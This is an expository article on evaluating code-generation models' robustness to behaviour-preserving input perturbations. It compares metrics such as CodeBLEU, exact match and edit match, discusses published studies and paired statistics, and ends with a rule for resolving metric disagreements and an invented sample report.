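Under a pass rate, an empty output and a program with one wrong symbol both score zero. The share of tests passed gives partial credit, but it depends on which inputs the tests contain. The incorrect version of `max` that always returns `a` would pass every test in which `a` is the larger number. Chen, Tworek and colleagues avoid this measure, which was reported for an earlier benchmark because few of its problems had been solved completely.

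Similarity scores can help describe such failures. Failed outputs that closely resemble the reference probably contain small mistakes, while those that score near zero may be fragments or empty. This distinction is useful when most outputs fail even before an attack, because the pass rate then cannot fall much further.

Recent work on code generation uses CodeBLEU as a secondary measure. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) tracks it during training, when pass rates are hard to interpret, but never uses it to choose between models. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses Pass@k as the main measure and adds CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L to show how close the code is to the reference. This can be useful in itself, for instance if a team wants new code to follow its existing style.

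Similarity scores can also measure the size of a perturbation. Wang and colleagues compared HumanEval code before and after their syntax changes and found average CodeBLEU match scores of 0.95 for the syntax tree and 0.94 for data flow. These figures show that the changes were small, but not that they preserved behaviour.

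## What a multi-metric robustness evaluation should require

Reporting several metrics does not correct a fault they share. If the reference no longer fits the altered input, BLEU, CodeBLEU and exact match all penalise the right answer. To avoid this problem, one recent study altered the reference along with the input, and another used no reference.

### Altering the reference along with the input

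Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, tested five tools that revise a Java method in response to a reviewer's comment. A reviewer might ask for a check that a value is not null, for example, and the tool has to return the method with the check added. The researchers took 2,032 such cases from GitHub projects, with the developer's own revision as the reference, and applied nine perturbations:

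- negate an `if` condition and swap its two branches
- insert a block that never runs and would throw an error
- insert a block that never runs and would assign a variable
- wrap the method in error handling that passes every error on
- swap two adjacent lines that do not depend on each other
- store a result in a variable before returning it
- copy a variable under a random name and use the copy from then on
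- give every variable a random name
- shuffle the existing names among the variables

The researchers made each change to both the input method and the reference, so if the input gains error handling, the expected answer has it too. When they renamed variables, they also changed the names in the reviewer's comment. They left out cases where the requested revision removed the code that a perturbation needed.

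A tool that makes the requested revision but removes the error handling fails this test. Pirouzkhah and colleagues see this as a sign that the tool has memorised patterns, although some users might welcome the tidier code. They also concede that a developer who started from the altered method might have written a different, equally valid revision.

The researchers tested each tool only on the cases it had solved on clean input, where at least one of ten attempts matched the reference exactly. Every tool's clean score is therefore 100%, so its absolute and relative drops are equal. To compare tools, the researchers used the 464 cases that all five had solved. On each tool's own solved cases, the worst drop in exact match ranged from 27.7% to 45.3%, with the largest for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned for this task.

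Pirouzkhah and colleagues also used CodeBLEU and two measures of their own. Edit match accepts an output that contains every edit in the reference, even if it contains others. Relative edit error measures how much the tool overdid the revision:

relative edit error = (tokens edited by the tool − tokens edited in the reference) / tokens edited in the reference

These are the results on the shared cases for the most damaging perturbation overall, the swap of `if` branches:

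| Tool | Drop in exact match | Drop in edit match | Relative edit error | CodeBLEU after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 33.3% | 16.1% | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 45.2% | 14.0% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 20.4% | 15.1% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.9% | 25.8% | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 30.1% | 21.5% | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The fine-tuned LLaMA has the largest drop in exact match and the smallest drop in edit match. It usually made the requested revision but also changed other code. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost the most cases under edit match, yet it has the second-lowest relative edit error, partly because that measure excludes every case that fails edit match.

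Across the 45 combinations of tool and perturbation, larger drops in exact match went with lower CodeBLEU scores (correlation −0.90, calculated from the published results). The correlation between drops in exact match and drops in edit match was only 0.53. CodeBLEU therefore added little information to exact match here, while edit match results often differed from it.

The study's summary gives the fine-tuned LLaMA a worst drop of 24.5% on the shared cases, but the detailed results give 45.2%, for swapping branches. The detailed figure looks more reliable because all five drops for branch swapping correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 93. Apparently only 93 of the 464 methods had branches to swap. The drops for swapping adjacent lines are consistent with a total of nine cases.

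Testing only the cases a model solved on clean inputs favours easy items and misses any case that the model fails when clean but solves after the perturbation. Luck also affects which cases qualify. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a case on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Ten new attempts would all fail 35% of the time even on the same clean input, and a researcher could mistake those failures for damage from the perturbation. Running the clean inputs a second time would show how much of the drop comes from chance.

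### Counting any change in the output

*Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a harmless change to the input alters any of several properties of the output. The system it tests translates COBOL into Java, and each translation goes through 12 true-or-false checks. These include whether the Java compiles, whether each variable that the COBOL code reads or writes has a matching use in the Java, and whether a language model judge gives the translation at least 5 out of 7.

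Let N be the number of original inputs and nᵢ the number of altered versions of input i. Let δᵢⱼ be 1 if any check gives a different result for altered version j than for the original, and 0 otherwise. Then

change rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [(1/nᵢ) Σⱼ δᵢⱼ]

Averaging within each input first gives all inputs equal weight, however many altered versions they have. For example, if two of an input's nine altered versions change the result of at least one check, that input contributes 2/9, or 22%.

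Ackerman and colleagues expanded 22 blocks of COBOL code to 210 by changing spacing, line breaks, comments, letter case and names, discarding attempts that left the code unchanged. The change rate was about 29%. Renaming had the largest effect, especially when the new names were meaningless. Among the other changes, spacing within lines, line breaks and letter case mattered most, so they suggest standardising the input's layout before translation.

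A change rate measures how often results change, not whether they get worse, so a rate of 29% does not mean that quality fell by 29%. Moving a full stop to a new line often changed whether the Java translation could be parsed, but most of those changes were from unparsable to parsable. A system that gave the same wrong translation every time would have a change rate of zero.

The rate also depends on how many checks the evaluator runs. If each of 12 independent checks changed 3% of the time, at least one would change 31% of the time. Change rates from different sets of checks are therefore not comparable.

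### Choosing the property, the perturbation and the reference

An evaluator should first name the property under test: correct behaviour, stable output or likeness to a reference. Suppose an attack changes a model's translation from `a > b ? a : b` to `b < a ? a : b`. The new translation still behaves correctly, but the output is not stable and is no closer to the reference. Unless the evaluation names the property, readers can't tell whether this change counts as a failure. Naming it also limits the claims that the evaluator can make afterwards.

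An evaluator testing for correct behaviour must confirm that each perturbation preserves what the code does. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examined 39 published transformations for C and C++ that were supposed to preserve behaviour. A manual check found that 23 of them changed the code's meaning.

Similarity scores cannot replace this check. Wang and colleagues found that adding dead code or converting a loop can lower CodeBLEU's structural scores, even though the code still does the same thing. Reversing a comparison does change what the code does, but section 2 showed that it does not change those scores.

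Running the original and altered programs gives better evidence. Mahmud and colleagues checked each of their transformations against about 43,000 tests from three Python projects, then ran each task's own tests on every altered version. They call this evidence rather than proof, because tests cover only some behaviour. In Python, for instance, swapping the operands of `a + b` is harmless for numbers but can change the result for text, and code that never runs can affect a program that inspects its own structure.

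Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, studied models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same job. They compared the behaviour of original and altered programs where possible, but could only parse the isolated Java methods in one dataset. An evaluator with such data needs to check a sample by hand, which takes programmers' time.

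If a perturbation deletes or scrambles information, as the subtree attack does, the evaluator should present the result as a test of recovering lost information. It also helps to give programmers a sample of the damaged inputs and count how many originals they can reconstruct. Without that count, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that nobody could have done the task.

When a perturbation changes the names or structure in the input, the reference should be changed to match. Pirouzkhah and colleagues could apply one Java tool to the input and the reference because both were in Java. For translation into C#, the evaluator needs a matching C# tool and must check that the two tools change corresponding parts of the code.

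An adapted reference is still only one of many right answers. The authors of an AI assistant for scientific instruments give a clear case in *VISION* (2024). Two models wrote short loops that move a sample through a range of angles and take a measurement at each one. The loops and both references do the same thing, but one reference writes `exposure_time=0.5` and the other just `0.5`. CodeBLEU reverses the models' order:

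| Reference | Qwen2.5-Coder | Mistral-NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Names the exposure time | 0.782 | 0.530 |
| Gives only the number | 0.433 | 0.824 |

Using several references and keeping the best score would reduce this effect, but someone would have to write the extra references. Tests avoid it, so evaluators interested in behaviour should run them wherever they exist. Similarity scores can fail to reflect large drops in correctness, as in the program-repair results from *HEJ-Robust*, where pass rates halved but CodeBLEU moved by less than a point.

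### Reporting scores and software

A table that gives only relative drops doesn't show which model did better on the attacked inputs. Evaluators should report clean and attacked scores alongside the absolute and relative drops. They should also report the metric's floor, which they can estimate by scoring each reference against an unrelated one from the same test set. This takes a few more minutes of computing and lets readers calculate the floor-corrected drop.

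Evaluations should report the number of items lost and gained alongside net scores. After Xu and colleagues rewrote the code, one language model's score rose by 0.31 points, but 3.5% of its judgments changed from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

An evaluation should report CodeBLEU's four component scores, because differences in names and differences in structure can produce the same total. The total also depends on the weights. Evtikhiev and colleagues wrote their own implementation and gave the two token-based parts weights of 0.1 each instead of the default 0.25. With their weights, the score for section 2's correct translation with different variable names rises from 76 to 91.

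Software versions can have an even larger effect. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) scored the same summaries with different versions of a Python toolkit and found that errors in its smoothing code changed BLEU by up to 97%. The PyPI page for k4black's CodeBLEU package warns that updates to a language's grammar can change the shape of syntax trees and therefore the scores. It advises users to record the versions of CodeBLEU, Tree-sitter and the grammar, which takes one line.

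### Comparing the same items

All models should face the same items, and the evaluator should compare their results item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this because it reduces uncertainty at no extra cost. For two models' scores A and B on the same items,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the models tend to find the same items easy or hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a worked example in which pairing reduces the variance by a third. The same reasoning applies to one model's clean and attacked results. Evaluators only need to keep the results for each item as well as the averages.

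Altered versions of the same function are not independent evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models with paraphrased questions, resamples whole questions for this reason. An evaluation of code models would resample whole functions, each with all its altered versions.

An evaluation that compares many models should also correct for the number of comparisons, since some gaps will look significant by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on a general-knowledge benchmark. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

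When outputs vary from run to run, the evaluator also has to decide how to spend a limited number of runs. Mahmud and colleagues show that the variance of an average attacked score for one task is

(Kσ² + ν) / R

where R is the total number of runs, K is the number of runs on each altered version, σ² is the variation in difficulty between versions and ν is the average random variation within a version. The result is smallest when K is 1, so it is better to run 20 altered versions once each than five versions four times each. Precision is still expensive. Their experiment took 17,280 runs, and with 20 clean and 20 altered runs per task, only a change of roughly 25 percentage points on a single task could be told apart from chance.

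Finally, the evaluator should separate the items that a perturbation changed from those it left unchanged. If a loop conversion applies to 20% of functions and lowers their pass rate by 50 points, the drop over the whole set is 10 points. Xu and colleagues report the drop for both the changed items and the whole set, along with the share of items changed. Their combined rewrites changed at least 94% of pairs, so the two figures were close, but single perturbations often apply to far fewer items.

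Some of these requirements rest on published experiments or practice, and others on the arithmetic in earlier sections:

| Requirement | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the property tested | Arithmetic: one output can pass by one standard and fail by another | Narrower claims |
| Verify that behaviour is preserved | Published: *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Mahmud and colleagues | Tests or manual checks |
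| Adapt the reference | Both: Pirouzkhah and colleagues, and the scores of faithful output | A second transformation tool |
| Run tests where they exist | Published: Rabbi and Yang | A safe environment for running code |
| Report clean and attacked scores, both drops and the floor | Arithmetic | A few extra scores |
| Report CodeBLEU's parts, weights and versions | Both: *VISION*, PyPI, and the worked examples | Longer tables |
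| Use the same items and paired intervals | Both: *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and the variance formula | Item-level records |
| Separate the items that changed | Both: Xu and colleagues, and the effect of coverage | Fewer items in the main comparison |

### Why one combined score is a poor remedy

Averaging metrics that disagree produces a number with no clear meaning. If a pass rate falls by 50% and CodeBLEU does not change, the mean drop is 25%, which describes neither the code's behaviour nor its similarity to the reference.

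Averaging metrics with equal weights also doesn't give them equal influence. CodeBLEU with equal component weights is one-quarter BLEU, so an average of BLEU and CodeBLEU is 62.5% BLEU. An average of relative drops gives more influence to exact match, which often falls furthest because it starts low and allows no errors.

Choosing a metric after seeing the results is worse, because the choice can determine which model appears more robust. Suppose two models are equally robust and each of four independent metrics favours one or the other with equal probability. At least one metric will then favour a given model 15 times out of 16. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that figure, but a researcher free to choose among them will still find support for a preferred model too often.

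### A rule for disagreements

An evaluator can prevent this by deciding beforehand what each pattern of results will mean. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* provides part of the model for such a rule. It compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists, and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. A rule for code robustness could be:

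1. Before the test, choose one main score that measures the property of interest, the kind of drop to compare and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Calculate a paired 95% interval for the difference between the models' drops. If the whole interval is on one side of zero, the model with the smaller drop is more robust in that property. If the whole interval is closer to zero than the smallest difference that matters, treat the models as equally robust, even if it excludes zero. In all other cases, the result is undecided.
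3. Do not let another score overturn this result. If one disagrees, examine its parts and a random sample of outputs, with the sample size fixed beforehand, and publish the explanation.
4. If no available score measures the property directly, as when a translation has no tests, rank the models only if every chosen score gives the same order with adapted references and floor-corrected drops. Otherwise, report that the order depends on the score.

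The fourth step will leave many comparisons without a winner. This is a drawback, but without that step the winner would depend on an arbitrary choice of metric.

### A sample report

The following report is invented. It compares two models, K and L, that translate Java into C#.

- **Main question:** does the translation still behave correctly?
- **Main score:** absolute drop in Pass@1, with one output per function. The smallest difference that matters is 5 points.
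- **Perturbation:** random five-letter names for all local variables. This changed 400 of 500 functions, and every altered function passed its original tests.
- **Reference:** local variables renamed to match the input.
- **CodeBLEU:** equal weights, script version 1.4, C# grammar version 2.1, floor of 20.

The results cover the 400 changed functions:

| Line | Result | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
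| 1 | Pass@1, clean → attacked | 85% → 80% | 70% → 58% |
| 2 | Absolute and relative drop | 5 points, 5.9% | 12 points, 17.1% |
| 3 | Functions lost and gained | 32 and 12 | 56 and 8 |
| 4 | Pass results that changed in a second clean run | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | Losses among the 260 functions both solved when clean | 18 (6.9%) | 50 (19.2%) |
| 6 | Exact match, clean → attacked | 12% → 5% | 45% → 38% |
| 7 | CodeBLEU, clean → attacked | 60 → 53 | 80 → 77 |
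| 8 | CodeBLEU drop: absolute, relative, floor-corrected | 7 points, 11.7%, 17.5% | 3 points, 3.8%, 5.0% |
| 9 | BLEU part | 48 → 34 | 74 → 71 |
| 10 | Keyword-weighted part | 52 → 40 | 76 → 74 |
| 11 | Syntax-tree part | 72 → 71 | 86 → 84 |
| 12 | Data-flow part | 68 → 67 | 84 → 79 |

Line 1 shows that K is the better model to use on code with bad variable names, because it passes more often both before and after the attack.

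On line 2, K has the smaller drop of either kind. The absolute drops differ by 7 points. If both models lost the same 14 functions and no other function changed for both, the paired 95% interval is 2.7 to 11.3 points, so K is more robust under the rule. Treating the four pass rates as independent would have given an interval of −1.4 to 15.4 points and left the result undecided. Over all 500 functions, the drops would be only 4 and 9.6 points, because 100 functions never changed.

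Line 3 shows that K's answers were less stable than its net drop suggests. Its pass result changed for 44 functions (11%), compared with 64 (16%) for L. According to line 4, chance accounts for only a small part of these changes.

Line 5 covers only functions that both models had solved, which removes the difference in clean performance. L still loses far more of them, so its larger drop is not due to attempting different problems.

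Exact match, on line 6, falls by 7 points for each model. The relative drop is larger for K (58%) than for L (16%) because K rarely matched the reference to begin with. Someone who looked only at the relative drop would call L much more robust.

L also does better on lines 7 and 8, and subtracting the floor does not change the order. The evaluator has to explain why this contradicts the main score, and lines 9 to 12 suggest a reason. K lost 14 and 12 points on the two token-based parts but only one point on each structural part, as would happen if its code used different names. L's largest loss was in data flow, which fits its lower pass rate.

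As planned, the evaluator read 50 of K's outputs that passed their tests but lost CodeBLEU points. In 43 of them, K had replaced the random names with descriptive ones. The renaming counts against K if the translation must keep the original names, but it does no harm if the aim is working code.

Averaging the three scores would not have settled which model is more robust. The mean relative drop in Pass@1, exact match and CodeBLEU is 25% for K and 12% for L, which favours L, but the mean absolute drop is 6.3 points for K and 7.3 for L, which favours K. Under the rule, the evaluator would report that K's translations keep their behaviour better when local variables have random names, and that L's stay closer to the reference text.
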